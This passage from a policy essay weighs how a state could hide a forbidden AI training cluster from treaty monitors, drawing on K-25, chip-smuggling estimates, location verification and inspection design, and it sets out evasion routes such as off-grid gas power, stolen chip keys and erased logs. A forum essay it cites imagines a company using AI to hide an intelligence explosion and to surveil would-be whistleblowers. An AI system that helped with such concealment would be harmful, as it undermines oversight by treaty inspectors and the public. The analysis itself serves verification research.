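Koopmanschap and Barten think power monitoring is relatively easy to evade at any scale, because an owner can generate electricity off the grid. Policies that press data centres to supply their own electricity may also make private power stations normal, and therefore less suspicious.

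The difficulty depends heavily on size, however, because a larger site needs more fuel delivered. K-25's station would have burned roughly a pound of coal for every kilowatt-hour, so at full output it needed about 2,900 tons a day, or nearly 60 railway wagons of 50 tons each. A modern diesel generator uses about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour. The table applies that rate to different loads, assuming road tankers that carry 30,000 litres.

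| Load | Diesel per day | Tanker deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge plant for one bomb a year, 30 kW | 180 litres | One every five or six months |
| 100 H100s, 0.1 MW | 600 litres | One every seven weeks |
| 1,000 H100s, 1 MW | 6,000 litres | One every five days |
| 10,000 H100s, 10 MW | 60,000 litres | Two a day |
| Large cluster, 150 MW | 900,000 litres | 30 a day |

A centrifuge plant could run on the amount of fuel delivered to a farm. Running a 10-megawatt cluster on diesel would take two tankers a day, which would be conspicuous in an office park but not at a port or a mine. At 150 megawatts, diesel is hardly practical, and the owner would probably burn about 850,000 cubic metres of natural gas a day instead. That much gas requires a pipeline, so a gas company would hold the kind of records the owner had left the electricity grid to avoid.

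Generators also make a site easier to see. An engine or turbine that turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity gives off 1.5 times as much heat as electricity. At that efficiency, a 150-megawatt cluster with its own gas plant would release about 375 megawatts of heat, 225 from the plant and 150 from the cluster, some of it through tall exhaust stacks. Outsiders could count the turbines at xAI's Memphis site in photographs. Solar panels need no fuel, but supplying 150 megawatts around the clock would take something like 12 square kilometres of them and a very large bank of batteries.

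An owner's best option might be to put the generators on a producing gas field, where they could burn gas before it reached any public pipeline. Flames, hot exhaust and heavy equipment are normal there. A monitor would have to notice that the field was selling less gas than its wells produced, and the only people with both figures might work for the field's operator.

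## Would its purchases give it away?

An owner who finds a discreet source of power still has to buy the machines that use it. K-25 needed thousands of parts that nobody had made before, and the Army ordered them from some of America's best-known companies.

### What K-25 had to buy

Uranium hexafluoride corrodes steel, so the diffusers, the tanks that held the barriers, needed nickel surfaces. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Chrysler's $75 million contract of 1943 at first called for solid nickel. That would have used up the national supply of a metal that weapons makers also needed. Carl Heussner, a plating expert at Chrysler, worked out how to plate steel tanks instead, which took about a thousandth as much nickel. Chrysler switched because nickel was scarce, but plating also removed the need for the order that metal traders were most likely to notice.

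Chrysler made the diffusers in a Detroit factory that Dodge Brothers had built for howitzers in the First World War. K. T. Keller, Chrysler's president, recalled in an interview published by the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the company moved its tank-parts work elsewhere and dug out part of the floor to gain headroom. Chrysler had shipped more than 3,500 diffusers by the end of the Second World War.

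It was harder to find a manufacturer for the pumps. Ingersoll Rand withdrew in early 1943, and two other manufacturers said that nobody could make them. Allis-Chalmers agreed to build a new factory for them before the design was settled. K-25's 2,892 stages needed two pumps each, or about 5,800 in total, and in August 1944 Allis-Chalmers still had orders for 4,880.

An outsider could have learned little from any one of these orders, but much more from seeing both the Chrysler and the Allis-Chalmers order books. The number of diffusers was close to 3,432, the number of stages in K-25 and its extension K-27, and there were nearly twice as many pumps as diffusers. The pumps also had to handle a gas 12 times as dense as air. Air has an average molecular weight of 29, so the gas had to have a molecular weight of about 350, and that of uranium hexafluoride is 352. A physicist who knew the equipment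 counts and the gas's density could have named the process and guessed that the owner wanted highly enriched uranium.

### How wartime priorities hid the orders

In peacetime, a customer who takes over whole factories drives up prices, and other customers complain. During the war, the War Production Board gave each order a priority rating that determined which orders manufacturers filled first. A manufacturer had to accept the order without learning what the goods were for.

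The Manhattan District's history of its priorities program explains that the project started in July 1942 with a rating of AA-3, the same as other war construction, partly to avoid attention. That rating was often too low. When the District wanted $5 million of equipment from General Electric in early 1943, 80 percent of the company's orders already had the higher AA-1 rating. Groves had arranged for the project's liaison officer in Washington to give individual orders the top rating, AAA, in such cases, without the detailed justification that the Board normally required.

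Over five months from October 1944, the District accounted for 41 percent of the value of all AAA ratings, compared with 23 percent for the rest of the Army. Anyone with the complete figures could have seen that an unexplained customer had the largest share. But few people had those figures, and the published lists of urgent programs left the project out.

Secrecy also produced oddities that a careful official might have noticed. Thordarson Electric, a Chicago firm that made transformers and filters, had more than 100 AAA orders from the project. The Board's Radio and Radar Division, which supervised the firm, had not issued the orders and did not know about them. During a gas shortage in the winter of 1944–45, the District discovered that officials had ranked several of its essential suppliers too low to be sure of fuel, because nobody had told them what the suppliers were making.

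The buyers sometimes avoided large orders. They bought 80,000 pounds of stainless steel for laboratory equipment two, three or four pieces at a time from wholesale and retail warehouses. They also acquired 5,000 new machine tools and about 4,000 second-hand ones. A government hiding a cluster in peacetime could not rely on a whole economy working under secret priorities, but it could buy in small lots and hide among many more innocent customers.

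### The narrow route to an AI chip

An AI chip package contains a logic chip, which does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply the data. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to the memory. The supply chain also includes three memory makers and ASML, but it involves so few firms that a monitor could watch nearly every route to a frontier chip if Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands cooperated.

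Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors would record each chip when it left the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data centre. Parties to the agreement would normally refuse to transfer chips or chip-making machines outside the system, and any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. As a last resort, governments could stop the production of new chips, since so few plants make them.

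Inspectors could check one company's figures against another's. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so 10,000 of them need 800,000 gigabytes. If the memory makers had sold much more than the declared chips contained, somebody would be making undeclared chips or storing memory.

The weak point in this accounting is waste, because chip factories always discard some faulty chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of findings from November 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s. If a factory falsely recorded 1 percent of that output as scrap, 8,000 chips would be missing from the accounts, equal to 20,000 H100s and enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 165 days. Inspectors would have to watch the destruction of rejected chips as closely as the delivery of good ones.

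A secret chip factory is a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could hide one capable of making frontier chips, though a treaty that banned much smaller training runs would have to consider simpler chips and factories. Seven of the eight proposals they compare include a registry of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal chip trade.

### Locating a chip from a distance

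Scher and Thiergart discuss two ways to confirm that a chip has stayed where its owner declared it. Inspectors can visit, count the chips and leave security cameras behind, which needs no new technology but does need access. Alternatively, the chip can report its own location by answering messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so the time a reply takes sets a limit on the distance:

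d ≤ c × t ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light and t the time between sending the message and receiving the answer. A server in Singapore that gets an answer within 3 milliseconds knows that the chip is at most 450 kilometres away, which rules out China. Slow networks make a chip seem farther away than it is, but they cannot make it seem closer.

The chip proves its identity by signing each answer with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart identify theft of this key as the main danger. An owner who extracted it could use a small computer in Singapore to answer in place of a chip in another country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that governments may have to replace chips already sold if their built-in security is too weak.

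American lawmakers have tried to make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have required location verification on advanced chips for export within 180 days of becoming law. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in its H20 chip, citing American calls for tracking features. In December 2025 Nvidia described optional monitoring software that would let customers see where their chips were. This would help a company find stolen equipment, but a company hiding chips would not install it.

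Even a perfect location check would not identify who is using a chip. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data and built AI models there on rented Nvidia servers. They planned to take the finished models home. They did not have to buy any chips or bring any into China.

### Chips without a known owner

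Nobody tracks chips this way yet, so outsiders estimate who owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts with total sales and divides them among buyers, using company statements, analysts' reports and news of large purchases. Koopmanschap and Barten took their figures from this work. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI could assign 15.7 million to particular companies and 1.12 million to Chinese buyers as a group, which left 3.36 million with other owners. These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, since Epoch AI elsewhere describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

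Many of the 3.36 million chips are probably not hidden. Epoch AI lists the likely owners as smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-supported projects, firms that run their own models, and research laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace all but roughly a million of these chips, and they treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

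A million chips is too high to be a useful limit on one cluster. A million H100s would draw about a gigawatt before cooling, and a site that large would be visible long before anyone finished counting chips. Smaller clusters are harder to detect. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run within a year, would be one part in 2,000 of the stock Epoch AI was trying to divide, and the estimates are nowhere near that accurate. Under the strictest draft treaty, which bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a million missing chips would be enough for about 22,000 forbidden two-year runs.

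The number of hidden chips could also exceed a million. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies, not buildings, so a government could conceal a cluster that belonged to one of the named owners. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the final buyer may receive the machine much later. The figures also exclude unsold stock.

The total has also grown since then. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the whole stock grew at that rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and the same unaccounted share would be 2.5 million.

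### Evidence from smuggling

Smuggling is the best available test of how well outsiders can track chips, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

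Indictments and press investigations allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending 2.5 billion dollars' worth of servers to a front company, which passed most on to China. Prosecutors specify in the indictment that 510 million dollars' worth reached China in April and May 2025. At the same ratio of price to computing power, those servers would equal about 29,000 H100s and could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in under four months.

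The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may not have gone to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. C4ADS (2026), the research group that worked with NTI on nuclear trade records, calls Megaspeed's ownership opaque and says its ultimate owners may have ties to China. C4ADS searched only six months of government records and thinks its findings understate the diversion.

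To estimate total smuggling from the known cases, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling becomes public. Its median guess is 25 percent, so each chip in a known case stands for four smuggled chips. At 10 percent it would stand for ten, and at 80 percent for little more than one. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling.

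Epoch AI therefore made a separate estimate from the market inside China, where reselling the chips is legal and journalists can talk to dealers. Multiplying the number of dealers by their likely sales gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the export side. Epoch AI compares the combined result with estimates from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents.

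| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 | not estimated separately | 159,000 |
| 2025 | not estimated | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | not estimated | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI used the CNAS method to estimate the Chinese market.

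Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' customs figures seldom match exactly, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain by bookkeeping alone.

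Trade statistics can also show where to look for smuggling before anyone has found a smuggler. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached 1.87 billion dollars in March 2025, up from 402 million a year earlier and 3.4 million the year before that. Malaysia was building many data centres at the time, which could also explain the increase. Washington had already asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025).

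These cases don't show that chips are impossible to track. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, had taken on much more work since 2022 while its enforcement budget fell in real terms (CNAS, 2025). It had no registry of chips and no right to inspect Chinese data centres, and a treaty could provide both. But a government trying to evade a treaty would have more money and better cover than the smugglers did. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes smugglers who were careless enough to leave a written record.

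### China's own chips and older stocks

A country that makes its own AI chips can avoid leaving a trail of foreign purchases. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power. Chinese production is still limited, which the think tank IFP attributes to American and allied controls on chip-making machines. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

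A cluster seven percent the size of the largest site can still be very large. Outsiders also know much less about computing in China than in the United States, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds. Tracking would work in China only if the government let inspectors into its factories. Koopmanschap and Barten do not settle how China and the United States would check each other's domestic enforcement.

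Chips bought before an agreement are just as much of a problem. High-Flyer, the Chinese investment fund behind the AI company DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The purchase was legal because it came before the first export controls. Those chips equal about 3,200 H100s and would take nearly three years to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, but a stock of newer chips would be much more useful. China also bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls, before Washington restricted them in April 2025.

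An agreement would have to begin with a declaration of existing chips, which inspectors would check against old sales records. Some buyers would have resold their chips, closed down or never kept track of serial numbers. A government that expected an agreement could also buy early, when a large order would not stand out. A hidden stock would become less useful for reaching the frontier as better chips appeared, but the government could still use it to exceed a treaty's fixed compute limit.

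### Transformers, chillers and payments

A cluster of 100,000 chips would also need large transformers, cooling equipment and high-speed network switches. If its owner ordered these early, as the Army did with K-25's generators, a monitor might get months of warning.

Most of this equipment has many other buyers. Factories and new housing districts need transformers, and hospitals need chillers. High-speed network switches are more distinctive, because few customers other than AI companies need such fast connections among thousands of processors. They would be a useful clue to a large cluster built with illegally obtained chips. An owner who scattered the chips among small sites and linked them over the internet would need far fewer of these switches.

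A cluster's payments might reveal more than its equipment. Ten thousand installed H100s cost 500 million dollars, slightly more than K-25 cost in wartime dollars. A private company could seldom spend that much without a bank, lender or auditor noticing. Megaspeed, founded in 2023, imported 4.6 billion dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware within about three years, and bank investigators are used to questioning such sudden growth.

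Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include financial intelligence. It would work best against companies that need foreign banks. A government could pay a state-owned firm in its own currency, and it could hide the expense in a defence budget, as the Army did with K-25. Financial records are also little help in detecting small violations, such as the $1.6 million network in Rahman's simulation.

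### Better evidence than for centrifuges?

Kemp's argument about centrifuges depends on a country being able to make the parts at home, but anyone trying to violate an AI treaty has to get thousands of chips from a handful of companies. A 10,000-chip cluster would also cost about 25 times as much as the one-bomb centrifuge plant that Kemp describes. For a country with few chips of its own, procurement is probably a stronger signal of a secret AI programme than it ever was of a secret enrichment plant.

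The argument against detecting a cluster through its purchases is that the goods are ordinary. Few customers besides Pakistan's agents wanted the inverters that helped to expose its centrifuge programme. By contrast, many companies buy 10,000 AI chips, and such an order could equally be for a chatbot, a weather model or a forbidden training run. The owner can also switch a cluster from permitted to forbidden work later without buying anything.

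Purchases are least likely to reveal a secret cluster in the countries that already have the most chips. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Either government could take 10,000 chips from a domestic cloud company and might need to buy only the trucks to move them.

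## What would human sources add, and how would the signals be combined?

Even a government that took 10,000 chips from a domestic cloud company would need people to drive the trucks, wire the building and run the computers. Any of them might talk to a foreign government. A few would know what the cluster was for, which the foreign government could not learn from satellites, power records or chip registries.

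### How many people would know

K-25 needed 25,266 people at peak construction, or about 130 per megawatt of its design load. Abilene needed more than 6,400 for over a gigawatt, or about six per megawatt. ThinkSet, a consultancy's magazine, puts the typical workforce on a large data-centre project at 1,500 to 3,000. At Abilene's ratio, a 13-megawatt site for 10,000 H100s would need about 80 builders. Small projects usually need more workers per megawatt, so 100 to 200 is a safer guess, though converting an existing factory might need fewer.

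Most of these builders would learn little. An electrician would know he was fitting out a data centre, which is more than most K-25 workers knew about their plant, but would have no reason to think this one was forbidden.

The operators would know more. If chips failed as often as they did when Meta trained Llama 3, a 10,000-chip cluster would stop unexpectedly about five times a day, or some 1,600 times in a 331-day run. Software would handle many of these stops, and the rest might keep 20 technicians busy in shifts. The project would also need guards, engineers to write the training software, and officials to approve the money. Nobody has published a count for such a project, but it seems reasonable to guess that 50 to 200 people would understand its purpose.

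If each of them has the same small chance of talking in any year, the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵀ

where p is the yearly chance for one person, n the number of people and T the number of years. The table gives the result for a project that lasts two years.

| People who understand the purpose | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
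| 200 | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 86% | over 99% |

Nobody knows the right value of p, which affects the answer more than anything else does. A government can lower it by picking loyal staff, watching them and threatening their families. The formula also treats people as deciding independently, but colleagues who share a loyalty may all keep quiet, and one defection may encourage others. Still, the table explains how K-25 could employ tens of thousands of people and keep its purpose from Germany. Few of the workers understood the process, and the Soviet Union got its best information from one of the few who did, Klaus Fuchs.

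Spreading the chips across small sites, as in Rahman's simulation, would require more technicians, so an owner can rarely reduce every kind of evidence at once.

AI systems could weaken this constraint by doing the engineers' work. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum essay, considers how an AI company might hide an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research and improve very quickly. A few researchers could direct thousands of AI workers, which cannot leave the building and whose memories the company can erase. The company could also use AI to search its staff's computers for signs of whistleblowing. In the middle column of the table, cutting the number of informed people from 200 to 50 would reduce the chance of a leak from 33 to 10 percent. Technicians would still have to repair the machines, but they would not need to know what the machines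 are computing.

The essay also argues that outsiders probably wouldn't believe a lone whistleblower, because people often exaggerate what AI can do. Heisenberg discounted the warning from Lisbon in 1944 even though he faced no such exaggeration. In the discussion below the essay, a reader suggested that a whistleblower should bring proof, such as logs or a large volume of internal correspondence. The author then became somewhat more optimistic about whistleblowers.

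### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Most proposals for checking an AI agreement include human sources. A United Nations brief (2025) lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to verify what AI developers do, alongside audits, software and hardware. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that these methods can test almost any claim, whether about a model, a company's practices or a chip factory's output.

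Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest offering whistleblowers rewards, legal support, anonymous channels and protection that extends across borders. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three whistleblowers shared 83 million dollars after Merrill Lynch agreed in 2016 to pay 415 million to settle a case about its misuse of customers' funds. An arms agreement would produce no fine to share, so governments would have to pay rewards themselves. A reward of one percent of the price of a 10,000-chip cluster would be about 5 million dollars.

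A determined government could stop its staff from responding to offers of money by blocking their calls and messages, so Wasil and colleagues also recommend regular interviews in person. Inspectors could ask several employees the same questions separately and look for inconsistencies. But the inspected government would probably know which employees were interviewed and could coach them beforehand.

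Spying does not require the consent of the country being monitored, and IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap and flood the world with disinformation, so that human agents become more important. But it also describes how counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where a case officer will meet an agent. Spies inside AI clusters may therefore become more valuable but harder to run.

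### Would anyone notice a large secret project?

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the non-profit research group the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed recent plan for an AI agreement, and it accepts that some chips will stay hidden. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The United States and China would gather their chips in data centres that each side could inspect.

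Scott Alexander, a blogger who did some of the plan's writing, summarises its numbers in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly because so many are in giant data centres but also by using customer records. China might hide the remaining 1.5 percent, but a secret project with so few chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised the plan for a podcast, likewise report that a project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

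The plan predicts that by 2040 improved technology, such as lie detectors, would make it possible to be very confident that no secret project existed. It also predicts, with less confidence, that somebody would very likely detect a project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents even without such technology. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, one reader gave a personal estimate of over 70 percent for the chance that spies would find a secret project in a world whose governments had destroyed their chip factories. The same reader noted that chips wear out, perhaps in about five years, so the owner of a hidden cluster would eventually need replacements that nobody was making.

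Another participant objected that the American and Chinese governments could hide more computing than anyone else, and that both could cheat. A third argued that fear of AI would not prevent this, because each side would gain by slightly exceeding the agreed limit. One of the plan's authors, discussing a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips during a much longer pause, conceded that the outcome was not "obvious either way".

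The 98.5 percent estimate is optimistic given the evidence from smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up about 3 percent of the world's stock, twice the share that Plan A expects to go missing. Two governments with access to every sales record would count chips more accurately than outside researchers, but only if both wanted to.

The hidden share would also be large in absolute terms. If the world had 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, 1.5 percent would be 750,000, enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 44 days. This would be tolerable under Plan A because the open projects would be far ahead. It would not be tolerable under a treaty that banned all runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, since any hidden run above the limit would be a serious breach.

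Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan would still require each government to trust the other's first declaration of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes about the evidence. He adds that, by the plan's own assessment, much of the necessary technology has not been built. The criticism about trust is strongest for the first declaration, because a government that leaves chips out at the start can follow every later rule and still have undeclared chips.

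### One hidden site among 10,000

A monitor with satellite images, power records and informants needs a way to combine the evidence. The base rate, or the share of candidate sites that are hidden clusters, matters as much as the accuracy of that evidence.

Suppose that a country has 10,000 buildings that could hold a forbidden cluster, and that one of them does. A test flags the right building 95 percent of the time and wrongly flags an innocent one 2 percent of the time. It will raise about 200 false alarms, because 2 percent of 9,999 is 200. The chance that a flagged building is the hidden cluster is

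0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.02 × 9,999) ≈ 0.005

or about half a percent. A second test of the same quality, applied to the flagged buildings, would clear all but 2 percent of the innocent ones. The table assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that an innocent building which triggers one is no more likely than any other to trigger the next.

| Tests that all flag the building | Innocent buildings still flagged | Chance that a flagged building is the cluster | Chance of missing the cluster |
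|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 4 | 18% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 91% | 14% |

If a building must trigger every test, each added test makes an accusation more reliable but also makes a hidden cluster more likely to be missed. A monitor can avoid some misses by pursuing buildings that trigger any two of three tests, but this produces more false alarms.

Monitors would not usually know whether a hidden cluster exists. If the chance that the country has one is 10 percent, a building that triggers all three tests has about a 52 percent chance of being the cluster, compared with 91 percent if a cluster is known to exist. If no building triggers all three, the chance that a cluster exists falls from 10 percent to about 1.6 percent. More searches that found nothing would lower that chance, but never to zero.

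### When the tests fail together

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the three tests are independent. Suppose they look for waste heat, a flat electrical load and high power use per square metre, and that 50 of the 10,000 buildings are cryptocurrency mines, which would trigger all three every time. Each test could still have a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, since the mines are only half a percent of the buildings. But about 50 innocent buildings would now trigger all three tests instead of a fraction of one, and the chance that a flagged building was the cluster would drop from 91 percent to less than 2 percent.

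A cluster's owner can also make several tests fail at once. Putting the cluster inside a large factory hides its heat, fans and electricity use. A government that runs the power company and the customs service can falsify both sets of records with one order.

Human sources are useful mainly because they make different mistakes from the tests. A technician who has worked inside a building will not mistake a bitcoin mine for a training cluster just because both give off heat. A report from a witness who was as accurate as one of the tests, and independent of them, would raise the chance in the mining example from under 2 percent to about 45 percent.

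Witnesses can be unreliable because of grudges, greed or loyalty to another government. General Groves sent Germany false reports in the names of captured agents, and a government hiding a cluster could do the same. Human evidence can also stop being independent once analysts handle it. An analyst who has already seen a suspicious photograph may read an informant's vague remark as confirmation, or ask leading questions. For example, analysts who feared that Germany had a plant like Oak Ridge were ready to see one near Hechingen.

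### Proving what a found cluster does

Finding a hidden cluster does not prove a violation. Weapons-grade uranium has few uses besides bombs, mainly fuel for naval and research reactors, so an unexplained trace of it is strong evidence of one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares data centres with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The same AI cluster can do permitted research, run commercial products or analyse intelligence, and inspectors could not tell which from the racks alone.

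A treaty can avoid part of the problem by making concealment itself a breach. Under MIRI's draft, an unregistered group of more than 16 H100s would be illegal whatever it computed, so inspectors would only have to count the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, notes that nuclear inspectors may similarly presume that a state has broken the rules if it refuses to cooperate. A treaty can also define the refusal as a breach. The presumption would be harder to justify for a university that had forgotten to register some old machines.

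Registration does not reveal whether the owner of a declared data centre is using it for a forbidden run. Inspectors would need to check the owner's account of the work. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the owner keeps a record of everything the chips did and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

Inspectors could leave only a very small share of a data centre's computation unaccounted for. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can do about 10²⁷ FLOP in 331 days. If inspectors accounted for 90 percent of that, the remaining tenth would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. To enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to account for 99.9 percent.

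Inspectors could test the record by choosing pieces of work at random and running them again on computers that both sides trusted. If a share f of the recorded work is false, k random checks catch at least one false entry with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If f is one-tenth, 30 checks give a 96 percent chance of detection. If f is one-thousandth, reaching 95 percent takes about 3,000 checks. The checks can catch an entry that does not reproduce, but an owner might write a forbidden training run as a series of steps that each reproduce and look like permitted work. Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguised code and data among the unsolved problems.

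Inspectors also need to see what the chips are doing without learning how the owner builds its models. Baker and colleagues propose devices, vetted by both sides, that would either tap the cables between chips or measure quantities such as power. Scher and Thiergart discuss a secure processor fitted beside each chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips.

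Daley doubts that any such scheme can fully separate evidence of compliance from secrets. A series of innocuous reports could reveal how often a laboratory starts experiments or how reliable its computers are. A government that stores the reports could also analyse them later with better AI. He wants the inspected side to be able to check what the monitors collected and kept, but says that whether this could work against a hostile state is conjecture.

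### Inspections at short notice

When evidence points to an undeclared building, the monitor needs a right to enter it. A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice that the inspected state has agreed in advance to allow. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and inspectors must gain access within 108 hours of arriving in the country. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, probably in part because of the political damage a false accusation could do. The calculation for 10,000 buildings suggests that false accusations would be common if governments acted on a single test.

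In four and a half days, an owner of AI chips could remove them or hide what they had been used for. Ten thousand H100s fit in 1,250 servers, which the owner could remove in about 30 truckloads of 40 servers each. If someone were watching, trucks leaving a suspected site would be incriminating, as they were in Iraq in 1991. The owner could instead leave the chips in place, stop the forbidden run, erase the logs and start using the chips to answer customers' questions. No test of the building would then reveal what the chips had computed the week before.

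Daley argues that detecting a forbidden run only after the owner has finished and copied the model provides information but no warning. The time available depends on the cluster's size. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 331 days on 10,000 H100s, so a month spent assessing a tip and arranging a visit would use less than a tenth of that time. On 100,000 H100s the run takes 33 days, and the same month would use nearly all of it. A treaty could therefore set shorter deadlines for larger suspected sites, which are also easier to find with satellites and power records.

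### Three ways of layering the evidence

All three main schemes combine methods, but they rely on different ones. The third column of the table draws on MIRI's draft treaty and on the report by Scher and Thiergart, who were giving their own views, not MIRI's.

| | Baker and colleagues | Wasil and colleagues | MIRI, Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Check what thousands of chips do over several months | Find forbidden training runs and data centres | Locate chips and prevent large training runs |
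| Structure | Six layers, each meant to be sufficient alone | Ten methods, each with known gaps | Chip tracking, with inspections where technology is missing |
| Human sources | Three of the six layers | Whistleblowers, and interviews during inspections | Whistleblowers and interviews for many kinds of claim |
| Satellites | A supplement | One of the ten methods | Less important than chip tracking |

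Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared computing is what its owner says it is and checking that no undeclared computing exists. Their six layers are security features built into chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They call these layers largely independent. If all six were fully independent and each caught only half of all violations, together they would miss one in 64. But a government that could keep its staff loyal would weaken the last three layers together, and an undeclared cluster may not have the devices that the first three require.

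Wasil and colleagues sort their methods by how much consent each needs. A country can use satellites, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence on its own. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need access, and location tracking and automatic reporting by chips need rules about hardware. They compare the combination to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. They name a way around each of the unilateral methods: an owner can put a data centre in a power station, use shell companies, pump heat into a large body of water, keep the organisation small, or use old or locally made chips. A careful owner who did all of these could evade every unilateral method at once.

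Scher and Thiergart, who put chip tracking first, also argue that access can replace technology. For example, inspectors could visit data centres until a secure processor for the chips exists. This makes an early agreement possible, but it requires letting foreigners into more buildings.

The schemes also differ in how soon governments could use them. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the layers that depend on chips and devices until research makes substantial progress, whereas the human layers need relatively little preparation. An agreement signed in a hurry would therefore rely mostly on inspectors, informants and spies, and its reliability would depend on how many people would have to stay silent for either side to hide a violation. IFP has proposed building one fully verifiable data centre, which governments could test before they had to depend on it.

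### Three inspections or seven

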